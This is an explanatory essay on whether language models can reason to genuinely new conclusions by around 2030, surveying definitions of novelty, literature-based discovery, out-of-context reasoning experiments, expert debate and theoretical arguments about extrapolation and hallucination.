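# Whether AI will reason to new conclusions beyond existing data by about 2030: the evidence and the expert forecasts

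## What counts as a new conclusion

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, code and mathematical arguments after training on very large collections of human writing. The forecasting question is whether such programs can reason to conclusions that no person has drawn and no document states, and whether they will do so better than people by about 2030. Researchers have argued over versions of this question since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, describes one camp that sees "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in the models and another that sees an inflated autocomplete. Its author expected the disagreement to last for years, partly because "useful" and even "novel" are less precise than they look, so these words need defining first.

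### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. In pre-training, the developer has the network predict which piece of text comes next and adjusts the weights slightly after each wrong prediction. The text and other data used are called the model's corpus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, says that pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The network learns whatever regularities help with prediction, without anyone writing in rules about chemistry or grammar, so outsiders find it hard to tell what a model took from the corpus and what it built from it.

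Developers then train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, they use chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, and a reward strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The reward can come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check on the answer. Automatic checks matter to whether a model can reach new conclusions, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts, and a line of argument that succeeds may be one that no person has written down. Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. The Safety Report attributes much of the recent progress in mathematics and science to these "reasoning systems".

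A model's training cutoff is the date after which nothing entered its corpus, so the model cannot have copied from that corpus a result that appeared later. The date is imprecise, however. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test for locating the cutoff, found several models with more than one partial cutoff, possibly because different training stages used data of different ages. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of how well models forecast events, treats the cutoff as only a rough proxy for what the weights contain. It excludes any question that was already open before the cutoff, since texts from that time may have given away part of the answer.

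Many current systems also include software that lets the model search documents, run code and keep notes. Developers call such a system an agent when it pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Running code lets the model do calculations it could not do by predicting text. Search lets it find papers published after its training cutoff, so it could copy a result even if that result is newer than its training data. Many agents working at once can try different approaches and share what they find. OpenAI used such an arrangement for its September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Its agents could run code and read a cached version of the internet, and they worked in groups whose members could communicate. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. Whether such a system's conclusion is new depends on what was in the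 material it could search, including the cached internet, as well as what was in its training data.

### New to whom?

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, writing about an earlier generation of programs, distinguished two senses of a new idea. An idea is "P-creative" (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who comes up with it, even if others had it before. It is "H-creative" (H for historical) if, so far as we know, nobody had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her remark is imaginative and P-creative, but it is not H-creative because Shakespeare made the comparison first.

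Language models require one more distinction, because the reader and the model have been exposed to different material. A conclusion is *new to a person* when that reader has not seen it before, even if it was published decades ago. It is *new to the corpus* when it appears nowhere in the training data or in anything the model could look up. It is *new to the world* when nobody had reached or recorded it before. A reader's surprise is not evidence for or against the last two kinds of newness. Boden's P-creativity, applied to a machine, corresponds to newness to the corpus.

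Researchers use "discovery" in different senses. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) defines a discovery as a statement that is true and absent from the training data. Its experiments count a discovery when a model exactly reproduces a chemical formula or a modified DNA sequence from a test set that postdates the model's training cutoff. The answers were already on record, so none was new to the world. This is a sensible way to run an experiment because researchers can check the model's output against known answers, but a headline about "discoveries" would mislead most readers.

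"Beyond the data a person has seen" is also ambiguous. It can mean a conclusion drawn from more data than anyone could read, or a conclusion that no data state. Machines have long produced the first kind, for example by counting every use of a word in a collection too large for any linguist to read. *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* (2026) shows that this is little evidence they can produce the second. It describes an AI agent that studied word use in a body of texts and reported, among other things, on the negative polarity of "utterly". A baseline experiment indicated that the agent's hypotheses were largely recalled from training, while its measurements required access to the texts. The agent could therefore have produced new numbers while testing an old idea. A conclusion fits both meanings only when a mass of data contains a pattern that nobody had thought to look for.

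### Retrieval, inference and discovery

Retrieval means giving back a conclusion that the corpus or a search tool already contains, perhaps reworded. Inference means reaching a conclusion from premises that do not state it. A model can get some facts only by retrieval. Kalai and Vempala, whose theory of model errors Uzunoglu and colleagues extend, call such facts arbitrary. For example, no rule determines that *The Shining* appeared in 1977, so a model can get the date only from its corpus or a search tool. But 2.345754 is smaller than 8.754 because of how decimals work, and a model can get this right even if its corpus never compares those two numbers. Going beyond the corpus in this weak sense is easy, and the serious dispute is about how far inference can go.

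Reasoning to a new conclusion can take several forms. Deduction derives what the premises already guarantee, as in a proof. Generalisation extends a pattern from observed cases to others. Abduction proposes a new explanation for observations, though that explanation may be wrong. Uzunoglu and colleagues think discoveries often come about this way.

A new conclusion counts as a discovery only if it is correct and important. Uzunoglu and colleagues address correctness by sorting the statements missing from a corpus by how probable the corpus makes them. Some are nearly certain, and these are obvious consequences. A vast number have a probability near zero and look no different from arbitrary falsehoods. Discoveries come from the "frontier" between these two groups, which contains candidates that the data make plausible but don't settle. If a fraction γ of what a model asserts on the frontier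 is true, the model produces γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every falsehood. That is one discovery per falsehood at γ = 0.5, and one for every nine falsehoods at γ = 0.1, where the guesses are bolder. On this account, a model that makes claims on the frontier will also be wrong there at a predictable rate, so someone has to separate the discoveries from the errors.

Whether a conclusion matters is harder to determine. The RAND commentary points out that anyone can make a correct new finding by linking several well-known facts in a simple chain, but that it is hard to find one that is interesting and important. Researchers judge interest and importance partly by taste and fashion. Boden likewise required a creative idea to be surprising and valuable as well as new.

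### Verifiers and Lean

A verifier is a procedure that checks a candidate answer without producing it. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given 300-digit number may be hopeless, but anyone with a computer can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. A laboratory experiment is also a verifier, though a slow and noisy one. A model that is wrong nine times in ten can still be useful if its answers can be checked quickly and easily.

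For mathematics, the main verifier of this kind is Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A person or machine writes the theorem and a proof in Lean's formal notation. A small core program, the kernel, then checks the proof, which is its only job. The larger tools that help write proofs may contain bugs, but those bugs do not make a false theorem pass, because the kernel still checks whatever the tools produce.

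Lean's kernel can accept a theorem that has not been fully proved. An author can leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry", or add an axiom that assumes what needed proving, and either may be in an earlier result on which the theorem depends. Lean's reference manual therefore tells readers to print the full list of axioms behind a theorem. It also groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones as proofs that may exploit flaws in the system. For these it recommends a stricter procedure, in which a person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file and a separate tool checks, in isolation, that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement.

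Proof checkers such as Lean can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone tries to state the famous open conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly covers only the even numbers up to 100. Lean will accept a valid proof of that statement, but the proof won't settle the conjecture. Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is new, so it will accept a correct proof copied from an old journal.

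### One example, several verdicts

In an invented example, one paper reports that compound K blocks a certain enzyme, and another, from a different field, reports that a crop fungus cannot live without that enzyme. A model is asked how to treat the fungus and answers that K should kill it. There may also be a note by an agronomist who combined the two findings and wrote down the same conclusion. The model gives the same answer in every case below, and the cases differ only in where the note is.

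| Where the agronomist's note is | What the model's answer is evidence of | To whom the conclusion is new |
|---|---|---|
| In the training data | Retrieval, or an inference that nobody can tell from it | At most the reader |
| On a website the model can search | Retrieval, unless the logs show that the model never opened the page | At most the reader |
| In a company's private files | Inference | The reader and the corpus |
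| Nowhere, and nobody has joined the two findings | Inference | The world |

Elchanan Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, makes the same point about real claims: the same output counts as reasoning or plagiarism depending on whether anyone can point to a near-duplicate in the training data. Outsiders usually cannot search that data, and the duplicate may be in another language or notation. Mossel also describes how false claims of novelty spread when a model truthfully reports that its search found no earlier source and the user then announces the result as new. However, finding a duplicate would only mean that the answer is no longer evidence of inference, since the model may not have copied it.

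Even the conclusion in the table's bottom row is not yet a discovery. K may block the enzyme in a test tube but fail to get through the fungus's cell wall, in which case the conclusion is new but false. Putting a few drops of K on a dish of the fungus would test this. If the fungus dies, the conclusion is correct, but it may still not matter, because growers already have three cheaper fungicides.

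A single right answer could also be luck. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, addressed this by building hundreds of similar cases from invented facts, so that no third document could already connect them. They trained models on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", each in a separate document, and asked in which city Russ's spouse was born. The models recalled each fact perfectly. They usually combined the two when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. When both facts appeared in the same training document, or in the question itself, the models sometimes answered correctly without written steps. These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. But the experiment shows that bringing the premises together can be part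 of the work, so if a review article had already discussed K and the fungus on the same page, its author would deserve some of the credit.

### Some discoveries, or better than people

If nobody had reached the answer about K before, and it is true and growers need it, then a model has reached a new conclusion that matters. This is the lower of two thresholds, and one well-documented case is enough to cross it. The higher threshold is that AI exceeds human capability at open-ended discovery, where the discoverer also has to choose the question and perhaps invent the concepts for posing it. No single case can establish this, because it is a comparison. Anyone making that comparison has to specify whether AI is being compared with a typical researcher, the best one or a whole field, and how much time and money each side gets, and has to count failures as well as successes.

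*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (April 2026) notes that many people expect AI to match top human performance at many or all mathematical tasks within a decade. It also notes that there was not yet a generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, outside narrow domains where the work is a search through a predetermined space. By September, however, Quanta Magazine was reporting the Navier–Stokes result, with a formal check in Lean, as a resolution of one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute published in 2000. If the result stands, it is strong evidence that AI has met the lower threshold, but weaker evidence for the higher one, since people had posed the problem, agreed that it mattered and set the agents to work on it.

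Two other papers from the summer of 2026 give reasons to keep the thresholds separate. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) ranks systems by whether they can create new concepts and new standards of evaluation. It finds that the headline results come overwhelmingly from the lower levels, where people have supplied the terms of the search and checking is easy and automatic. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes six levels of autonomy, starting with ordinary computational tools, and argues for reporting autonomy separately from capability, reliability and the importance of what a system finds. A system under close human direction may produce something remarkable while a laboratory that runs itself finds nothing of interest. "AI will make discoveries by 2030" and "AI will be better than scientists at making discoveries by 2030" are therefore different forecasts, and a forecaster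 who offers a new proof as evidence for the second still has to argue that it supports more than the first.

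## Drawing conclusions from facts scattered across many documents

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described the situation in the invented case of compound K, where two papers each held half of a conclusion. Two groups of researchers can publish facts that together imply something neither group knows, and if they don't read each other's journals, the implication can go unnoticed for years. Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge" because anyone could have read the premises, but nobody had drawn the conclusion.

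In Swanson's pattern, one set of articles reports that A affects B, another reports that B plays a part in C, and no article connects A with C. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), A was fish oil in the diet and C was Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold. Some articles reported that fish oil made blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump, while others reported that Raynaud's patients often had blood that was too viscous and platelets that clumped too readily. Swanson inferred that fish oil might help these patients. In 1989 DiGiacomo and colleagues published a double-blind trial of 32 patients, in which fish oil delayed the narrowing in people with the primary form of Raynaud's but did not help those whose Raynaud's came with another disease.

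The mixed result is typical of this kind of inference. Even if A affects B and B matters to C, it doesn't follow that A affects C, because the effect may be too small or B may be a symptom of C rather than a cause. B is also much easier to find when A and C are both known. Someone who already suspects a link between fish oil and Raynaud's can search for terms that the two literatures share, but someone starting from Raynaud's alone has to consider everything that is involved in it, and then everything that affects those things.

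### Predicting materials from old abstracts

A computer can look for such links without understanding either literature. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues did this in *Unsupervised Word Embeddings Capture Latent Knowledge from Materials Science Literature* (*Nature*, 2019). They took about 3.3 million abstracts and gave every word, including the names of chemical compounds, a list of 200 numbers called an embedding. Without any chemical knowledge built in, their software adjusted the numbers until words that appear in similar contexts had similar lists.

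The team then ranked compounds by how close their embeddings were to that of "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn a temperature difference into electricity. Some compounds ranked high although no abstract had mentioned them together with thermoelectricity. They had appeared near words that often appear near "thermoelectric" in other abstracts. This is a statistical version of Swanson's pattern, with many weak middle terms instead of one strong one.

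To test whether the ranking had predictive value, the team trained separate versions of the model on abstracts published before successive years, starting with 2001. Each version picked 50 compounds not yet studied as thermoelectrics, and the team checked what researchers reported afterwards. On average, a compound from the top 50 was eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied one to appear in thermoelectric research within five years. It was three times as likely as a random unstudied compound with a non-zero band gap, an electronic property that useful thermoelectrics generally have, so the band gap alone does not explain the result.

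However, a material can appear in later research without working well. Materials scientists read the same abstracts and follow hints in them, so a program that predicts what they will study next has partly learned their habits. The team also checked the program's top picks with physics calculations, and the results were favorable, but the team made none of the compounds. The method shows that old text can contain usable evidence for a conclusion it does not state. The program gave no argument for its choices, and people had chosen the property to look for.

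### Facts that a model learned separately

Large language models might do more, because they can state what they have inferred. Researchers call it out-of-context reasoning when a model infers a fact from many training documents, none of which states the fact or appears in the prompt. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Connecting the Dots*, using facts they had hidden themselves so that they knew exactly what each document contained.

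In the researchers' best-known task, the model had to identify hidden cities. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos meaningless names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements giving the distance or direction between one of these places and a known city. A typical document gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't guess from a near neighbour, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that it couldn't match them to a memorised table. Each model saw 5,045 such statements for each hidden place but was never told which city it was.

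The researchers then asked what City 50337 was, without showing the distances again or letting the model write out its reasoning. Ten fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They could also use the answer to choose a food eaten in the hidden city, giving the correct option an average probability of 57% when the wrong options were foods from neighbouring countries.

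A person with a globe and three of the distances could solve this puzzle in minutes. It was harder for the model because each distance came in a separate document, and training rewarded it only for predicting the next distance. The model still connected the meaningless name to Paris, though it could have predicted the distances well without doing so. It could put the connection into words and combine it with facts about France from its earlier training.

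The other four tasks varied what was hidden:

| Hidden fact | What the training documents showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The bias of a coin | Single flips | Low accuracy overall, but the probabilities that models gave separated a 70% coin from an 80% coin in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 runs |
| An arithmetic function | Single inputs with their outputs | GPT-3.5 could write out most of the simple functions, but struggled with more complex ones |
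| A pair of functions with no name attached | Three inputs and outputs from one of the two | Poor, though better than the baseline |
| Whether each of several variables is 0 or 1 | Whether sums of the variables were odd or even | GPT-3.5 gave the correct value a probability of 80% on average |

The coin task shows that the models were pooling evidence, since telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. In the functions task, the models also did well on functions such as x + 883, which is some evidence that they weren't only recognising familiar formulas. But they found it much harder to combine two things they had inferred. When asked for the result of applying one hidden function to the output of another, GPT-3.5 beat the baseline by only 6%.

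Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training documents into the prompt, again without letting the model write out its reasoning. GPT-3.5 then essentially failed on the city, coin and odd-or-even tasks. This suggests that it had worked out the hidden facts during fine-tuning rather than piecing them together from memory when asked. The comparison doesn't show that models generally join facts better through training than through reading, because the prompt contained far fewer examples than the training data and the model couldn't reason about them in writing.

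All of these hidden facts were new to the corpus only in a narrow sense. No document could have identified City 50337 as Paris, because the researchers had just made up the name. But the model had already learned a lot about Paris, so it only had to connect the new name to it. The researchers had also built a clean set of documents about a single puzzle, whereas the evidence for a real unknown fact is scattered among billions of irrelevant pages. They thought models of the time were unlikely to manage the more complex inferences that would make this ability dangerous.

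GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. This suggests newer models would do better still, but comparing two models, which may differ in design and training as well as size, can't show by how much. The percentages come from models that are now several generations old.

### Why a stored fact may not be available

Two related lines of work found that a model can have a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it when a chain of inference requires it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) described one such failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned models on invented sentences such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give Hawthorne's name than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of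 the time, but when given the parent, it could name the child only 33% of the time. The problem disappears when the sentence is in the prompt, which means the models could do the logic but had trouble recalling the fact in the reverse direction.

This matters for Swanson's pattern. Suppose a model has read only that fish oil lowers blood viscosity. To answer a question about Raynaud's, it would need to go the other way, from viscosity to the things that lower it. The training data probably states well-known facts in both orders, but obscure facts, which are the most likely to be still unconnected, may appear in only one. The curse has exceptions. The models in *Connecting the Dots* could invert functions they had seen only in the forward direction, perhaps because they had learned from other text what inverting a function means.

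The second failure is in two-step inference without written reasoning. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and looked inside the network for signs that it had first identified the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then used that to find his mother. For some kinds of relation, they found this two-step route in more than 80% of prompts, but overall the evidence for the second step was weaker than for the first. Larger models improved on the first step but not on the second.

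The models that Balesni and colleagues trained on facts about Russ and Hay also failed at this kind of step, but they succeeded when one of the two facts was invented and the other was a real one they had already learned. That fits the hidden-city task, where the identity of City 50337 was new and French food was familiar. It also suggests that a model without written reasoning would connect a new finding with textbook knowledge more easily than it would connect two obscure findings, as Swanson did.

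Current systems can avoid both failures by writing out long chains of reasoning and looking things up. If a model has the article on fish oil and the article on Raynaud's in its prompt, it doesn't have to recall either one, and the inference is short. But it still needs a reason to open those two articles out of millions.

### Finding the paper that inspires a hypothesis

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that choice in *ResearchBench*. They assumed that most hypotheses come from combining a research question with a few pieces of outside knowledge, which they call inspirations. Their example is backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. The question was how to adjust a network with several layers, and the inspiration was the chain rule from calculus.

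Researchers used a language model to split each of 1,386 papers published in 2024, across 12 disciplines, into a question, a summary of earlier work, the inspirations and the final hypothesis. Five doctoral students checked 62 of the papers and found no major error in 91.9%. For each paper, the team mixed the two or three cited works that had inspired it with other papers to make a list of 75. About a third of the added papers were close to the topic, a third were from the same discipline and a third were from unrelated ones. The model was given the question and the titles and abstracts, and narrowed the list to 15 and then to three.

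Random picking would keep 4% of the true inspirations in the final three. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best of the twelve models, kept 45.65%, with about 75% in energy science but only about 35% in physics. Among Meta's Llama models, the score rose from about 12% with one billion weights to 38% with eight billion, but only to 45% with 70 billion. Liu and colleagues inferred from this that the skill depends on an intuition that models acquire by reading millions of papers in pre-training, and that later training in reasoning adds little. Their evidence on reasoning training is thin, because they tested few models trained to reason at length.

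Finding nearly half of the inspirations is impressive for models of that date, but the test was easier than a real search. The answer was always among the 75 papers listed. The question came from the finished paper, whose authors knew what had worked and may have phrased the question to fit it. Some of the papers may also have circulated as preprints before 2024, so the connection could have been in the models' training data.

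When models picked a paper that had not been an inspiration, it was nearly always close to the topic. GPT-4o put about 10% of the nearby decoys into its final three, and fewer than 0.1% of those from unrelated disciplines. Nearby papers are probably more likely to be inspirations in general, but a model with this preference will be weakest at connecting distant literatures, and specialists are also likely to miss those connections because of the distance.

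To test whether the models could form a hypothesis from the right inspirations, Liu and colleagues gave them the true ones and scored how many key points of the published hypothesis they reproduced. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen Plus, scored 57% of the maximum. Several models were also poor at judging hypotheses. When shown the same two hypotheses in both orders, the smaller Llama model contradicted itself 92% of the time because it tended to pick whichever came first. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself 19% of the time. A system that generates many hypotheses and keeps the best needs a much more reliable judge than the smaller Llama model.

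### Dwarkesh Patel's question

Long before these results, in August 2023, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel told Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the models had memorised nearly all of human knowledge but had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew so much would notice when two things cause the same symptom, and would see a cure.

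Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries and said he didn't really know why the models' greater knowledge had not already given them an advantage. His best guess was that a discovery takes both knowledge and a fairly high level of skill, and that the models lacked the skill. He expected biology to suit them, because progress there depends on knowing many things, and he thought the models were "on the cusp" of putting those things together.

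Patel repeated the question on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, this time with the example of someone who noticed that magnesium deficiency has effects in the brain similar to those of a migraine. Magnesium supplements, he said, then cured many migraines. The example is another of Swanson's, from *Migraine and Magnesium* (1988), and it supports Patel less well than he supposed. "Cured" is too strong, because trials of magnesium have had mixed results. Swanson was also an expert on scientific literature who had gone looking for pairs of fields that should be connected, not just a well-read person who happened to notice a link.

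The blogger Scott Alexander, one of Patel's guests, replied that people rarely make such connections either. English speakers know the words "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps", but hardly any notice that the words share an old root meaning luck until they read it in an etymological dictionary. Likewise, many educated people looked at maps of the Atlantic without proposing that the continents had moved, and farmers bred animals selectively for centuries before Darwin and Wallace realized that something similar could happen in nature.

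Patel answered with the example of David Anthony, an anthropologist who inferred that languages from India to Europe had a common source among one group of people, years before genetic evidence supported it. Anthony based this on the related words these languages share for "wheel" and similar things, and on the fact that wheels are only about 6,000 years old. Alexander replied that Anthony was a gifted specialist who had thought about the subject for years. I think this is right, but it only lowers the standard that Patel set for people. It doesn't explain why models that have read far more than Anthony had not matched him even once.

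The number of possible connections is part of the explanation. A million facts can form about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of them worthless. Alexander thought that people cope because good heuristics rule out most pairs before anyone consciously considers them. He suggested that software could make a model work through combinations and note the promising ones, but expected it to be overwhelmed without better heuristics. Adding a checking step would help only so much, because a critic that wrongly approved just one worthless pair in 10,000 would still pass on about 50 million.

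Other replies blamed the way people had trained and used the models. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Patel's other guest, said that pre-training does little to reward making such connections, and that developers had mostly not built software to make a model try. Patel objected that Google DeepMind had tried, and that if such training is hard to set up, discoveries may be further off than Kokotajlo believed. The software engineer Sean Goedecke also blamed missing software around the model. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) revisits a 2023 quip that the models had made discoveries and "we just haven't asked them", and concedes that this had become less clear.

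In *LLM Daydreaming*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern noted that a model doesn't learn from its own thoughts, because its weights stay fixed after training, and that it does nothing between requests. Human researchers keep thinking in the background and sometimes have ideas about things they had not been considering. Gwern proposed imitating this with a loop in which a program draws two stored facts at random, one model looks for a connection that isn't obvious, and a second model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Good results go back into the store and can be combined with other facts. Most of the work would be wasted, and Gwern guessed that the loop might make a model up to 20 times as expensive to use, which few customers would pay for. The proposal depends on the second model being a good critic, and Gwern offered it as an illustration, without an experiment.

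In a separate online exchange, Abram Demski asked for counterexamples to Cole Wyeth's claim that language models had produced no novel insights. The answers included a step in a mathematical argument and a chemist's story of a model that solved a synthesis problem, apparently without any source online. Wyeth found both weak, because the researchers could have filled in the mathematical step themselves, and if models make many suggestions to many chemists, people will hear about the lucky ones. Another participant replied that a single example is enough to show that models can have insights, lucky or not. Both points hold, since Wyeth's point about luck concerns how often models have insights rather than whether they can.

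By late 2026, the claim that models had produced nothing new was hard to defend. An AI result on the unit distance problem, a question about points in a plane, had connected distant fields of mathematics. The Navier–Stokes result, if it stands, is also new. It supports the replies about effort and software, because OpenAI set many agents to work on the problem. But the underlying model was also far more capable than those of 2023, so Amodei's explanation could account for the result too.

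Neither result is quite what Patel described, because both problems were already famous, whereas the person in his example notices a cure that nobody had asked about. Researchers could test that ability by repeating the design of Tshitoyan and colleagues with a current model. They would give it the medical literature up to some date, let it choose which connections to propose, and count how many later proved true and how many proved false. Specialists would need to do the same task with the same literature and time, since Patel's claim was about what a well-read person would have noticed.

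## The argument that a model cannot go beyond its training data

Some people who doubt that AI can make discoveries argue from how developers build language models rather than from what the models have done. If they are right, Patel should have expected the missing connections, and any apparent discovery is retrieval that nobody has traced yet. The argument has three premises:

1. A model learns the distribution of its training data, meaning how probable each possible text is.
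2. A new conclusion lies outside that distribution.
3. A model cannot reach what lies outside the distribution it learned.

The conclusion follows only if "distribution", "outside" and "cannot" keep the same meanings throughout the argument. Each can mean more than one thing, and no single set of meanings makes all three premises true.

### The sample and the distribution behind it

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) treats a training corpus as a sample from a much larger distribution of possible documents, just as a pollster treats 1,000 interviewed voters as a sample of the electorate. A model that learned only the sample would repeat its training documents, while one that learned the larger distribution would also give some probability to sentences that nobody has written yet.

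The first premise is roughly true if it refers to the larger distribution from which the training data is sampled, which pre-training is meant to approximate. But then the second premise is doubtful. A theorem that someone will prove next year is missing from the sample, but its proof will probably use familiar notation and mostly familiar steps, so it may already have a small positive probability in the larger distribution.

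### Interpolation and extrapolation

Sceptics often put the second premise in geometric terms, saying that models interpolate between their examples, whereas a discovery requires extrapolation. The usual definition relies on the convex hull of the data, which for points on a flat sheet is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all of them. A prediction at a new point is interpolation if the point lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside.

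Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that by this definition models almost never interpolate. A photograph is a point with one coordinate for every pixel value, so it lies in a space with thousands of dimensions. They cite a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, a new point will almost certainly fall outside the hull unless the number of examples exceeds 2^(*d*/2)/*d*. That is about 50 examples in 20 dimensions, but 11 trillion in 100. These figures are rough because the theorem holds exactly only as *d* approaches infinity.

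The reason is that a point is outside the hull if it is more extreme than every example in even one direction, and more dimensions give it more directions in which to be extreme. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) similarly notes that most of the volume of a high-dimensional object is near its boundary. The outermost 5% of the radius contains 14% of the volume of a three-dimensional ball and 99.4% of the volume of a 100-dimensional one.

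Balestriero and colleagues also tested image collections, because real photographs don't fill a ball evenly. They used a trained network to turn each image into 512 numbers and kept a random few of these. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, 90% of the test images were inside the hull of the training images when they kept 10 numbers, 26% when they kept 20, and 1% when they kept 30. New photographs can fall outside the hull even if photographs vary in only a few important ways, because a single curve that winds through many dimensions takes an enormous number of examples to enclose new points on it.

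If "outside" means outside the hull, the third premise is false, because image classifiers routinely work there. This shows that the hull is the wrong boundary, but not that models can discover things, since recognising an unfamiliar cat doesn't count as a discovery. Balestriero and colleagues likewise concluded that whether a new case falls inside or outside the hull is a poor indicator of how well a model will handle it.

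How far a new case lies from the training data may be a more useful measure than whether it lies outside them. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that all its test images fell outside the convex hull of the training data, but only to a "significant yet limited" extent. It also matters whether the pattern in the data continues beyond them. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that, for certain classes of functions of infinitely many variables, a learning method can make stable predictions outside the region it sampled, though its error may shrink more slowly there. The proof depends on assumptions about the functions, and nobody has a comparable guarantee for a language model proposing a new drug.

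### How much probability lies on unseen statements

The third premise can be tested with a method that statisticians developed to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements, of which 200 occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next statement will be one the corpus doesn't contain is about 200/1,000, or 20%. This probability is called the missing mass. The estimate works because a statement removed at random from the 1,000 has exactly a 20% chance of appearing nowhere in the other 999, and the next statement to arrive is in much the same position.

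With 1,000 statements, an error bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) guarantees with 95% confidence only that the estimate is within about 16 percentage points of the true figure. With a million statements, the margin is about half a point.

Kalai and Vempala used the missing mass to explain why language models state falsehoods. They consider a calibrated model, which means that the statements it generates with a given probability have about that probability, on average, in real texts. If 20% of real statements are missing from the training data, a calibrated model has to generate statements that aren't in the data about 20% of the time. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove more generally that a calibrated model must give some probability to statements outside its corpus whenever there is any missing mass. A model can therefore state things that aren't in its training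 data.

But most of those statements may be false. Kalai and Vempala's theory concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, and for every true statement of this kind there are a great many plausible false ones. They prove that a model generates such falsehoods at a rate no lower than the share of facts that occur only once in the training data, minus the model's calibration error and two terms that are small for a large corpus. If 200,000 of a million facts occur only once, and the calibration error is 5 percentage points, then at least 14% of what the model generates will be false.

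So a weaker version of the third premise holds for facts about lunch. The model may state a truth that wasn't in its training data, but it can't tell that truth from falsehoods. The theorem doesn't apply to arithmetic or other facts that follow from rules, so its relevance to scientific discoveries depends on whether they are more like facts about lunch or more like arithmetic.

### Testing the theory on materials and DNA

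Uzunoglu and colleagues take a position in between. They point out that Kalai and Vempala's theory allows almost no discovery because it assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This is plainly wrong in chemistry, where known compounds make some unknown ones much more plausible than others. Replacing the assumption with their frontier of plausible candidates let them prove upper and lower limits on how often a calibrated model makes discoveries. Both limits rise with the share of facts that occur only once in the training data.

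Suppose that share is 20%, calibration is perfect and the corpus is large. If frontier statements have at most a 50% chance of being true, discoveries make up at most 10% of what the model generates. If each frontier statement has at least a 10% chance of being true, and half of the model's unseen statements fall outside the frontier, discoveries make up at least 1%.

To test this, the team fine-tuned two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 12B, whose training cutoffs were in mid-2024. In the materials task, a model received a set of chemical elements, the desired properties and a description of a crystal's geometry with the elements removed, and had to give the exact formula. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 copy. The team kept the number of training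 examples fixed and varied the share whose combination of elements occurred only once, from none to all. In a similar second task, the model had to find a single change to a 200-letter stretch of DNA that would produce given levels of activity in three types of cell.

Success rose with the once-seen share in both tasks and for both models. When gpt-oss-20b had 16 attempts at each material, it found 21.3% of the formulas when the share was zero and 27.8% when it was one. To test whether more varied training sets explained the effect, the team built sets that all contained the same 5,000 combinations, and the effect remained. Training on the same examples three or five times made the models less well calibrated where the share was high, and the effect disappeared, as the theory also predicts.

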